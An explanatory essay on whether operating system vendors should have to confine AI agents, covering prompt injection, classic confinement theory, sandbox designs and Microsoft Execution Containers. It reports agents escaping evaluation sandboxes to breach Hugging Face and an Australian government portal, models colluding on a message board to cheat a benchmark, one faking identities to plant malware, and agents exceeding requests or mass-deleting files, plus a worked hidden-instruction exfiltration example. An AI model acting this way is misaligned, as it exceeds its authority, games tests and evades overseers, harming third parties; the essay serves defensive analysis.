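# Should Operating System Vendors Be Obliged to Provide Standard Confinement for AI Agents?

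## The question, the parties and the events behind it

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages, with little step-by-step instruction from a person. An operating system, such as Windows, macOS, Linux, Android or iOS, is the software that controls a device's files, programs and network access, so every agent on a laptop or phone acts through one. The question is whether the companies and projects that supply operating systems should have to build in a common, enforced boundary around agents, or whether containment should stay with the companies that build the models and the agents.

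### One agent on one laptop

An accountant, for example, might run OpenClaw on a Windows laptop. OpenClaw is an agent program that people install on their own machines and connect to an AI model, in this case Anthropic's Claude. The accountant asks it to collect this month's invoices from email and put the totals in a spreadsheet.

The model developer is Anthropic, which trained the model. The agent maker is the OpenClaw project, which wrote the program that gives the model its tools and runs it as an agent. The operating system vendor is Microsoft, which supplied Windows. The deployer is the accountant, who put the agent to work, though if an employer had installed OpenClaw on all its staff's laptops, the employer would be the deployer. One company often holds several of these roles. Anthropic also makes Claude Code, a coding agent, and Google both trains the Gemini models and supplies Android.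 The vendor's role can also be split between projects. On a Linux laptop, one project supplies the kernel (the core of the system) and another assembles the package that contains it, and people disagree about which of them a duty should bind.

When OpenClaw starts, Windows by default gives it the accountant's rights. The agent can open the invoices, but it can also open the tax returns, client files and family photographs, and it can delete them. Rights that a program holds because of who started it, whether or not its task needs them, are called ambient authority. Ordinary programs have it too. A spreadsheet program could in principle erase the photographs, but hardly anyone worries about this because its developers decided what it would do when they wrote the code. An agent's next action, however, depends on text the model has just read. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), a post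 from the company's security researchers, describes this shift from fixed application code to content that arrives while the program runs.

Now suppose that one of the invoices contains an instruction, in white letters on a white page, to send the client list to an outside address. The accountant can't see it, but the model takes in the whole document as one stream of text, and current models cannot reliably separate the material they should work on from the instructions they should follow. If the agent sends the list, this is a case of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Ambient authority is what allows the agent to carry out the injected instruction. Windows would not detect a problem, because a program with the accountant's rights read the accountant's file and sent an email from the accountant's account.

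Confinement means limits on what a program can read, change or send, enforced from outside the program. Outside enforcement matters because a rule in the agent's own settings, such as one forbidding it to touch the client list, is only text that the model may disregard. If Windows held OpenClaw to the mailbox and one spreadsheet, the agent could still read the hidden line asking for the client list, but it could not open the file. A confinement policy lists the files, network destinations and other resources that a confined agent may use. Standard confinement adds a common interface, stated guarantees and a public test, and is open to any agent on the system, whoever made it.

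### What an obligation could mean

People who say that vendors "should be obliged" to offer standard confinement may mean quite different things. The mildest is a *duty to provide*, under which Microsoft would have to make it available to agent makers and users. OpenClaw's developers could build on it or ignore it. If they ignored it, the accountant would have to find the feature and switch it on to be any safer.

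Under a *duty to default*, Windows would confine OpenClaw from its first start unless the accountant, or the firm's administrator, chose otherwise. Most people leave defaults alone, so this would protect far more of them. Such a default is also harder to build than it sounds, because Windows would have to identify which programs are agents, and OpenClaw looks like any other program from the outside.

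A *duty to enforce* would go further still by requiring Windows to refuse to run an agent outside confinement, even if the accountant wanted it to. The accountant could then not undo the protection with a careless click. But an accountant with a good reason to give an agent access to the whole disk could not do so, and Microsoft, which sells its own agents, would gain some control over how its rivals' agents run.

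The strength of the duty and the means of imposing it are separate choices. A technical standard is a published specification that vendors can choose to adopt. A purchasing rule is a condition set by a large buyer, usually a government, that will not buy computers without the feature. Regulation is law, backed by penalties. Any of the three can carry a duty of any strength. A ministry could require that agents run confined by default on the laptops it buys, even if no law requires this of laptops sold in shops. A statute could require vendors to provide confinement but let others decide whether to use it. A standard obliges nobody by itself, but it matters in practice because a contract or statute can refer to it instead of describing the technology.

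Much of the disagreement about vendor duties comes from failing to distinguish these combinations. The fear that owners will be locked out of their own machines is a serious objection to a duty to enforce confinement, but barely applies to a duty to provide it. The complaint that agent makers will ignore an optional feature applies mainly to a duty to provide.

### Agents with their users' full rights

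Two developments in 2026 turned the confinement of AI agents from an engineering topic into a political one. The first was the spread of personal agents like the accountant's.

Microsoft said that by February, programs like OpenClaw were quickly appearing in companies' trial projects. OpenClaw had few built-in security controls. It could take in untrusted text, download and run add-on code (called skills) from outside sources, and act with whatever credentials its user had given it. Microsoft's researchers warned that credentials and data could leak, and that someone could tamper with the agent's stored memory. TechRadar's *Microsoft says OpenClaw is unsuited to run on standard personal or enterprise* reported their advice to keep OpenClaw off ordinary personal and work computers altogether. Microsoft, which makes Windows, thus seems to have conceded that an ordinary Windows machine, as people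 had it set up that February, could not safely run such an agent.

Harms that have already happened are better evidence than warnings, and one came to light on August 10. Sharma (2026) recounts in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, based on Australian reporting, that a man named Andrew, who works at an Australian AI company, asked OpenClaw, running Claude, to book a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the software normally allowed. It also removed another person, a stranger who had never installed the agent, from a waiting list, which Andrew had not asked it to do. No hidden instruction was reported, so the agent apparently went beyond an ordinary request.

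The other case involves a user's own files. In September, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported that Claude Code had allegedly wiped out a developer's work at nearly 500 files a second. That speed leaves no time to notice a mistake, whereas a person deleting folders by hand would probably have noticed something wrong within the first few.

TechRadar qualifies its account with "allegedly", and *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) uses "reportedly". If both accounts are accurate, operating system confinement could have limited the file deletion but would not have prevented the gym hack. An agent restricted to writing in its working folder could not have deleted files elsewhere, though how much that would have saved depends on where the 48,000 files were. Booking a class requires connecting to the gym's website, so any workable confinement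 policy would have allowed the connection the agent used to do the harm.

### Agents that left their tests

The second development came in the summer of 2026, when one model developer after another admitted that its models had got out of closed test environments, often called sandboxes. Developers use these environments before release to test how well a model can attack computer systems, and the environments are supposed to keep the model away from real targets.

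OpenAI made the first disclosure on July 21, when it said that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). The models had been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard scored test. Before the breach, they had been swapping notes on an internal message board for weeks without staff noticing, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the clean-up. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he described the incident as "possibly the first of its kind".

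OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* that by July 31 Anthropic had announced that its models had breached three organisations. On the same day in early August, OpenAI and the British government's AI safety laboratory disclosed further cases. In one, an agent faked identities to plant malware, Constantin (2026) writes in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*. Meta confirmed an incident on August 6, a day after launching its first coding agent. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents all took place during internal evaluations, not during customer use.

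On September 18, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a security test. The test's target was a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test and had also run Meta's, said that the model should not have had internet access but that it had been available by mistake. Irregular also said that the same faults on its side had led to incidents with other developers' models, and that it had since fixed them. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Confusion about who is responsible for the boundary, which is easy to imagine on an accountant's laptop, therefore also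 arose between specialists testing dangerous capabilities.

Nobody knows how many similar escapes there have been, but Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands may have happened over the summer.

The case with the largest political consequences was a breach of an Australian government website. Early on June 19, Australian time (still June 18 in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal with figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)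 uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. On September 10 the company wrote to an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there opened the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

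The direct damage was small. The government said that the agent had reached no personal information, and the data it took has since become public. Officials closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, conceded in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) that the information had not been behind "a particularly high fence", but objected that nobody had asked the agent to get past it. On November 10 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose financial penalties, and accepted an inquiry's recommendation to consider reforming the criminal law. It remains unclear whether the breach broke existing Australian law. The planned standards, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)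 describes them, would apply to companies that develop the most advanced AI, not to operating system vendors.

These incidents give some support to a vendor duty, but less directly than the headlines suggest. The developers and their contractors ran the test machines and could have put any boundary they liked around them. In Irregular's tests, somebody had left a network connection open, and a law requiring Microsoft or Apple to offer confinement would not have closed it. A boundary that blocks the network until somebody deliberately opens it might have, which is some reason to require vendors to turn confinement on by default. The Medicare breach looks more like the gym booking, because an agent researching health spending has good reason to visit a public statistics portal, and a list of permitted destinations could easily have included it.

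In these incidents, even the firms that know the models best failed to contain them and often failed to notice, despite having every reason to be careful. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps businesses manage software flaws, asked Osmonbekov "what chance do the rest of organizations and governments have to contain them?" Individual users, such as an accountant with a laptop, have even less chance than those organizations and governments.

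On a personal machine, the burden of confining an agent falls mainly on whoever installs it, just as in a test it falls on the developer and the evaluator. IMDA, the Singapore government's media and technology authority, advises OpenClaw users to be prepared to put guardrails in place themselves. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, the security company Sophos expects even organisations with deep AI and security experience to find this difficult. Operating system vendors have begun to offer tools for confining agents, such as Microsoft Execution Containers. The guidance that US agencies issued in October 2026 is voluntary and, as Johnson reports, addresses AI companies.

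## What confinement is and what an operating system can enforce

Operating systems first acquired protection mechanisms to stop people who shared a computer from harming each other, whether by malice or by mistake. In *Protection* (1971), Butler Lampson pointed out that programs need protecting from one another for the same reasons. Two years later he considered a case much like the accountant's, in which someone has to give private data to a program that someone else wrote.

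### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who lets a borrowed program, called the service, use their data. Even if the customer gives the service only the files it needs, it can do the job badly or pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can see wrong results but usually has no evidence of a leak. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines confinement as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. Engineers now also use the word for limits on what a program can change.

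Some of the escape routes on Lampson's list are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the service's owner collects later, or sending a message to another of the owner's programs. The service can also use odder routes, such as encoding a few bits in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. It can even alternate between heavy computing and idling, so that a cooperating program on the same machine can read a message from the slowdowns. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, because nobody built it to carry information.

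Forbidding a confined program from calling any other program would close these routes, but it would also cut the program off from the operating system, and Lampson called it quite impractical. The usable rule is that anything a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. Even this rule is hard to apply to agents. OpenClaw sends what it reads to Claude, which runs on Anthropic's computers, and cannot take its next step until it gets an answer. No boundary on the laptop can keep the invoices from Anthropic, so the accountant has to trust the company with them.

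Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint on a running program, not a property of the program itself. Microsoft could therefore confine OpenClaw without changing its code. But Lampson did not promise that a program that works unconfined will still work when confined, so agent makers would have to test their agents under confinement and often adapt them.

### Least privilege, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

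In 1975, as now, nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles in the section of their paper called *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Three of them matter most for agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. It is the opposite of ambient authority. The principle is harder to follow with agents than with ordinary software, because the privileges an agent needs depend on the user's latest request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs permission only to open that issue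 and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. An ordinary app's developer can settle its permissions before anyone installs it, but no developer could have written these two policies in advance.

Under fail-safe defaults, a program starts with no access and gets only what somebody has granted. People forget items whether they list what a program may access or what it may not, but omissions from a list of permissions are easier to notice. If the accountant forgets to grant the agent a folder it needs, the job fails and the accountant notices. If the accountant instead lists forbidden folders and forgets the one with last year's tax returns, the agent can read them and nothing appears to go wrong.

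Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Current agents often lack this. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default*, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that the checks sit in individual tools. When an agent's file-editing tool blocked a write to a file, the agent could still write to it through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. A check in the kernel would catch both attempts, because every program has to go through the kernel to open a file. Security engineers have long required that such a checkpoint be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof and verifiable. Li and colleagues conclude that a rule written into an agent's instructions meets none of these requirements.

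### The confused deputy

A program can also do damage when every check works as designed. Norm Hardy saw this happen in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, kept usage statistics in a protected folder, and the staff had given it permission to write there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

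*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) traces the loss of the billing file to a compiler that held authority from both its user and the staff, and had no way to specify which authority it was using. Barring the compiler from writing output to the protected folder would have blocked users with proper access, and protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

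An agent that obeys the hidden line in an invoice is a confused deputy, since it uses the accountant's authority for a stranger's purpose. Capabilities would help less here than at Tymshare. The compiler's code kept the user's request separate from its own record-keeping and lacked only a way to specify which authority to use for each. A language model keeps no such separation, so it cannot reliably match the right capability to the right instruction. Confining the whole agent reduces the authority it can misuse but does not cure the confusion because, as Li and colleagues note, confinement creates no second level of privilege inside the agent.

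### One website, six attempts

Lampson's 1971 paper also introduced the access matrix, the standard way to write down who may do what. Each row represents a subject (a person or program that acts), and each column represents an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over that object.

The matrix can give a single running program its own row, but in most systems the rows are user accounts. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains that systems which attach a list of permitted subjects to each file need subjects with names that don't change, and running programs start and stop all the time. So OpenClaw has no row of its own and uses the accountant's. Confining a program means giving it its own row with fewer rights.

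Suppose a web developer runs an agent on a small company's web server to update its website. The confinement policy lets the agent write to the site's folder, read the server's configuration file and connect to two network addresses, the model developer's and that of the service where the company keeps copies of its code. The server also holds the web developer's private key, a secret file that gives access to other machines.

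| | Site's folder | Server configuration | Private key | Outgoing connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web developer | read, write | read, write | read, write | any address |
| Web server | read | read | none | none |
| Confined agent | read, write | read | none | two addresses |

Without the policy the agent would have the web developer's row. With it, six things the agent might try turn out as follows.

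1. The agent changes the opening hours on the home page. The system allows it, since this is the job.
2. The agent tries to rewrite the server configuration so that strangers can upload files. The system blocks it, because the agent may only read that file. Trying again through the shell doesn't help, since any program that the agent starts inherits its limits.
3. The agent tries to read the private key. The system blocks it, although nobody thought to forbid it, because the key is not on the list.
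4. The agent tries to send the configuration file to an address that it found in a visitor's comment. The system blocks the connection.
5. The agent deletes every page of the site. The system allows it, because the policy's right to write includes the right to delete, and the kernel can't tell a redesign from vandalism.
6. The agent copies the database password from the configuration file onto a public page. The system allows this too. The agent may read the one file and write the other, and the web server then shows the password to anyone who visits.

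The password leaks through the simplest of Lampson's escape routes, in which the confined program writes a file and somebody outside reads it. This leak uses neither of the two permitted addresses. If the site's pages contain code, the agent can do something worse by writing a small program into a page. The web server then runs that program outside the agent's boundary and with the web server's rights. Lampson's rule would require confining the web server as well.

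A better policy would have prevented most of this. The company could have kept the password in a separate file and had the agent write to a draft folder for a person to check and publish. How well the boundary works depends on the list of what the agent may access, and writing that list takes some knowledge of how websites work.

Enforcing the list is the easier part. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that confines agents' commands on Linux using controls already in the kernel. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of the same sort, including attempts to read outside the granted folders and connect to unlisted addresses, and the tool enforced the policy each time. Sandlock can also keep an agent's changes to files separate until somebody accepts or discards them, which would have saved the deleted pages.

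### From process limits to a separate computer

Several kinds of boundary can enforce a policy, and they differ mainly in how much the agent still shares with the rest of the machine (the host). Sharing matters because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between users, according to *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. A container gives a program its own view of files and the network but runs it on the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

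| Boundary | What it isolates | What the agent still shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on a process | Whichever files, connections and kernel requests the policy covers | The kernel and everything the policy leaves out | A detailed policy for each job |
| Separate user session | The user's private files and running programs | The kernel, files open to all accounts and usually the network | A second account, and moving files between the two |
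| Container | Files, processes and network settings | The kernel and any folders the user connects | A package to prepare and keep up to date |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system, including its kernel | The hardware, the software that simulates the computer and any connected folders | Memory and disk space for a second system |
| Separate computer | Everything stored or running on the user's machine | The local network and any online accounts the agent can log in to | A second machine to buy and maintain |

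Slow startup used to be a good reason to avoid the stronger boundaries for small jobs, and it still counts against some of them. A coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. On a typical Linux workstation, Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, for a total of about 6. Docker, the best-known container system, took about 44 times as long. They give typical startup times of about 300 milliseconds for Docker without administrator rights and about 100 for Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine. At forty commands a minute, starting a fresh container for each would take 12 seconds of every minute, and Sandlock would take about a quarter of a second. An agent can avoid most of the container's delay by keeping one open for the whole session, but then a file that one command has tampered with is still there for the next.

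Once running, a database handled as many requests under Sandlock as it did unconfined, within measurement noise, but only about 76% as many under Docker. Checking the destination of each network message added about 35 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes. Python and several common build tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. These are preliminary figures that Sandlock's makers measured on one machine, so they show little about Windows or macOS, but they do make it hard to argue that process limits are inherently too slow for agents.

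Process limits are weak because a flaw in the shared kernel could let a confined program out. Wang and Zheng exclude such flaws from what Sandlock promises to handle, and they still recommend a small virtual machine for hostile programs from several customers on one machine. A separate user session has the same weakness and is also coarse. Miller and colleagues note that people sometimes create an account for one program, but this still doesn't distinguish between two runs of that program. An agent that handled payroll in the morning would keep its access to the payroll files while it updated the website in the afternoon.

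A virtual machine shares much less. The 1975 paper describes it as a simulated processor that has its own memory, storage and connections and does not detect other virtual machines on the same hardware. But Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester's conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine is not enough to contain the AI agents most capable of hacking.

A separate computer shares no kernel and no processor, so even the covert channel through slowdowns disappears. Microsoft's researchers in effect recommended one when they advised people to keep OpenClaw off their ordinary machines. But the accountant wants the agent to work on invoices, so it needs access to them from the second computer. If the accountant gives it the password to the mailbox, the mailbox is as exposed as before. A stronger boundary protects what stays on the host, but not the data and passwords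 given to the agent.

### What the system cannot judge

Suppose the accountant asks the agent to email the month's totals to a client, and the policy permits a connection to the mail provider. The agent sends the totals and then, prompted by the hidden line, sends the client list to a stranger through the same provider. Both times, the kernel detects a permitted program sending encrypted data to a permitted address. Christodorescu and colleagues describe this as a case of the semantic gap, the difference between the low-level actions a system can observe and what those actions mean.

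Finer rules can narrow the gap a little. Sandlock can limit web requests by site, page and type, so it could let an agent read from a service but not post to it. Most connections are now encrypted, and for those this works only if the confined programs accept a special certificate that lets Sandlock read their traffic. Even then, these rules can't distinguish an email to the client from one to the stranger, because both are sent with the same type of request to the same page.

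The system also can't monitor what happens in remote accounts. The laptop's access matrix has columns for its own files and connections, but a cloud mailbox is a column in the mail provider's matrix, where the agent appears under the accountant's name. If the agent empties the mailbox, the deletion happens on the provider's computers and under its rules. The laptop can withhold the password or refuse the connection, but it can't allow reading and forbid deleting. The gym's waiting list was beyond the laptop's control for the same reason.

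*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposes rebuilding the operating system around this problem. It observes that users authorise a task while systems hand out raw resources, which an agent can combine to do something nobody authorised. In the proposed design, an agent must first declare what it will read, where its output will go and which steps need a person's approval. The system then creates only the operations in that declaration. A gateway holds the passwords and carries out the outside actions, so the agent never has a password to leak.

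Such a system could stop and ask before the agent emails the stranger. But someone has to write the declaration, and the design assumes that its source is trustworthy. Christodorescu and colleagues list deriving such policies automatically from a user's request as an open research problem, one that becomes harder once the agent has read text from strangers. A law that required vendors to filter actions by intent would require them to solve that problem first.

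### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives a general reason to expect this kind of failure. It argues that the layers beneath an application can't completely provide a function that depends on knowledge only the application has. An incomplete version in a lower layer may still be worth having because it improves performance.

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The data may go wrong on the first disk, in either computer's memory, in the copying software or on the network, and either computer may crash halfway. A perfect network would remove only one of these dangers. To be sure of the result, the transfer program has to read the copy back from the second disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with the original's.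 Once the program does this, a more reliable network reduces the number of repeat attempts but doesn't make the final copy any more correct.

Applied to agents, the argument is that the operating system has none of the information needed to judge whether an email is harmful. That depends on what the accountant wanted, who the recipient is and what the text means, and the agent maker, the mail provider and the accountant each know some of this. On this view, the checks belong with them, and a boundary in the operating system is an incomplete duplicate that burdens every program, including those that don't need it.

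It may even do harm by encouraging false confidence. Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at MIT that checked data on each hop between machines, so programmers assumed their files were safe. But one machine along the way swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while the data sat in its memory, where no check applied. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand against old printouts. Agent makers who hear that the operating system keeps agents safe might likewise drop their own checks.

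A defender of confinement can reply that damage comes in degrees, unlike the correctness of a file copy. An agent that can write to only one folder can't erase the others, whatever it was trying to do and whether or not anyone understood it. The file example also depends on the program at the end working for the user. In a prompt injection, that program is the part that has failed, so it makes little sense to leave the checks to it.

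The 1984 paper allows for this reply. It says that applications should encrypt their own data, but that network encryption can also serve as "one more firewall" against a program that deliberately sends out what it shouldn't. It treats the two as complementary, and calls the end-to-end argument a guideline, not an absolute rule. The argument is therefore a good objection to the claim that confinement makes agents safe, but a poor one to the more modest claim that confinement limits what they can destroy or give away.

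Agent makers can also design their agents so that a boundary blocks more. The danger comes from combining private data, text from strangers and an outside connection in one agent. An agent maker could split the accountant's job into two parts, one that reads the invoices with no network access except to its model, and another that sends email without seeing the invoices. Deciding where to split the job takes knowledge of the task, but the kernel can enforce the split. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock to run such divided jobs, and they warn that a hijacked part can still tamper with the data it passes on. If it can pass on only a column of totals, those totals may be wrong, but it can't easily leak the client list through them.

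### Recognising an agent

A boundary protects people only if the system applies it to the right programs. Complete mediation requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. The kernel can identify which running program made a request, but not whether that program is an agent. Many agents run inside general-purpose software such as Python, which also runs backup tools, scientific calculations and many scripts that nobody would call agents. Agents and these other programs open files and connections in the same way.

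The available clues for identifying an agent are poor. Anyone can defeat a list of known agents' names by renaming a program. Wang and Zheng use command names only as a hint that a job has entered a riskier phase, never as the boundary itself. Watching for connections to the big model developers would flag a translation tool that takes no actions, and would miss an agent whose model runs on the laptop. Software developers' build tools routinely start other programs and rewrite hundreds of files in a minute, so this behavior doesn't reliably identify an agent either. An update can turn a text editor into an agent. An agent can also write an ordinary script for the computer to run a week later, with no model involved.

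The operating system could rely on makers to declare which of their programs are agents. Well-known makers with a reputation to protect would probably comply, and many harmful accidents involve their programs. But makers who find confinement inconvenient, or anyone with bad intentions, could choose not to declare. The alternative is to confine every program, as phones largely do. The system would then not need to identify agents, but much laptop software expects to have its user's full rights and would stop working.

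This matters little for a duty to provide confinement, because the agent maker or the user asks for the boundary and the system only has to supply it. But a duty to confine agents by default, or to refuse to run them unconfined, must either rely on honest declarations or cover all software.

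## What Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and iOS provide for agents now

All five major operating systems can already confine a program, and their vendors mostly built this ability without being legally required to. Phones confine every app a user installs, but on a laptop an agent generally runs with its user's full rights unless its maker, its user or an administrator restricts it. Microsoft has recently done the most to change this, starting with one of its own agents in October 2025.

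### An account and a desktop for the agent

That agent was Copilot Actions, an experimental feature that clicks and types in a user's programs to do jobs such as sorting files. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) said the agent would have an agent account, separate from the user's, and would work in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The separate account gives the agent its own row in the access matrix. Microsoft also promised that the criteria it uses to decide which security flaws to fix would cover the workspace, so a way out of the workspace should count as a flaw in Windows. Agents that integrate with Windows would need a signature from a trusted source, which lets Microsoft block bad ones.

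According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), turning on the Windows agent feature let agents read and write in six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Our accountant probably keeps invoices, tax returns and family photographs there. At first, users could withhold these folders only by turning the whole feature off. By December, test versions of Windows asked for consent and offered three settings for each agent (always, ask every time, never). Each setting apparently applied to all six folders together.

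Few people would have come across any of this by accident, because the setting was off by default and only an administrator could turn it on. Once on, it applied to everyone who used the machine. Developers at other companies had only the prospect of a private preview.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft previewed a broader offer, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), at its Build conference on June 2, 2026 (*Windows platform security for AI agents*, 2026). MXC is a software kit that agent makers build into their products. The maker writes a confinement policy in a structured text file, which lists the folders an agent may read, the folders it may change, and its access to the network and the clipboard. MXC translates this policy into whatever isolation the machine offers. A maker can put a single command, an add-on, or the whole agent in the container.

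Microsoft first provided two kinds of isolation. Process isolation restricts a program within the user's own session and suits coding agents, which run many short commands. Session isolation runs the agent under a separate account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard, and Windows records everything done from that account as the agent's work. Microsoft left small virtual machines for later, although it acknowledged that models were getting better at escaping sandboxes and that such machines would make escape harder. Only the options still to come were backed by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, although SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents* described MXC in general as backed by one.

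Process isolation relies on AppContainer, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8 in 2012. Microsoft's *Create Process in Sandbox* documents an experimental Windows function for starting a confined program. The program that launches the agent calls this function and passes it the policy. AppContainer is off unless the policy turns it on. If a policy lists permitted folders but leaves AppContainer off, the call fails and nothing starts. A permission that Windows doesn't recognise also stops the launch, because Microsoft did not want to start a program in a weaker sandbox than its maker intended. A mistake in the policy therefore usually produces an error. If the maker starts the agent in the ordinary way, without calling this function, the agent runs without a sandbox and Windows reports no error.

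Agent makers can also misuse the function in ways that Windows can't catch. Each sandbox needs a name, and two sandboxes with the same name share their permissions. An agent maker who used one name for the morning's payroll job and the afternoon's website job would merge the access that the two policies were supposed to separate. A program already inside an AppContainer cannot use the function, because Microsoft has not decided how nested sandboxes should work. An agent maker who wants to confine parts of a job separately must therefore split it from outside the container.

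In June, Microsoft presented OpenClaw as running securely on Windows with MXC, four months after its own researchers had advised people to keep that agent off ordinary computers. But Microsoft warned in MXC's public code repository that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Some policies MXC generated were too permissive. On Windows, it couldn't yet block a folder inside a permitted one, or restrict an agent to chosen network addresses without a proxy (an intermediary program that checks each message's destination). Developers could reasonably experiment with the preview, but the accountant should not have relied on it.

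Microsoft removed the warning on October 6, 2026, and released the first stable version the next day. According to dsebastien's technical notes, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, Windows containers now enforce blocked folders, and Microsoft has committed to keeping the interface stable through version 1. The virtual machine options are still experimental, though one reportedly starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 megabytes of memory. Removing the warning didn't change the isolation mechanisms, and dsebastien still advises treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not as a barrier to a determined attacker. This is one developer's judgement, but GitHub's documentation also describes the MXC sandbox in its coding agent as a lighter form of isolation. On the discussion site Hacker News, one programmer had almost no confidence in the code, while another thought that even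 a common front end to existing sandboxes was valuable, because setting them up consistently is hard.

It is unclear which editions of Windows 11 have MXC. The June preview needed version 24H2 or later, and SC Media reported that it was for the Pro and Enterprise editions. If Microsoft still excludes the Home edition, many of the people with the least help don't have MXC.

### Who asks for the boundary on Windows

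*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement of the October release, states that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". Developers or a company's administrators write the policy, and the agent can't change it. A self-employed accountant is neither a developer nor an administrator with a ready-made policy, so the accountant's protection depends on what OpenClaw's developers chose to request.

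Agent makers can choose to confine only part of an agent. In June, GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, added an MXC sandbox to its Copilot coding agent. Users had to switch it on in each session, and it covered the shell commands that Copilot started. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes the same arrangement for coding agents in general, in which the agent runs in the user's session with the user's rights and its commands "can" run inside containers. If an agent maker confines only those commands, the agent's other tools, such as a built-in file editor, remain outside the boundary. Li and colleagues found similar gaps.

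Agent makers have adopted MXC fairly quickly. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw and Replit among the agents that supported it at the October release, and Claude Code and Perplexity among those to follow. The mechanism is therefore not reserved for Microsoft's own products. But support means only that an agent can use a container, and the list does not show how strict the policies are or whether they are on by default.

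MXC also has an audit mode, which records the files and connections a trusted tool uses and produces a policy from them. The tool runs without a sandbox during recording, so Microsoft warns developers never to use this mode on code they don't trust. The method works better for a tool that does the same thing every day than for an agent.

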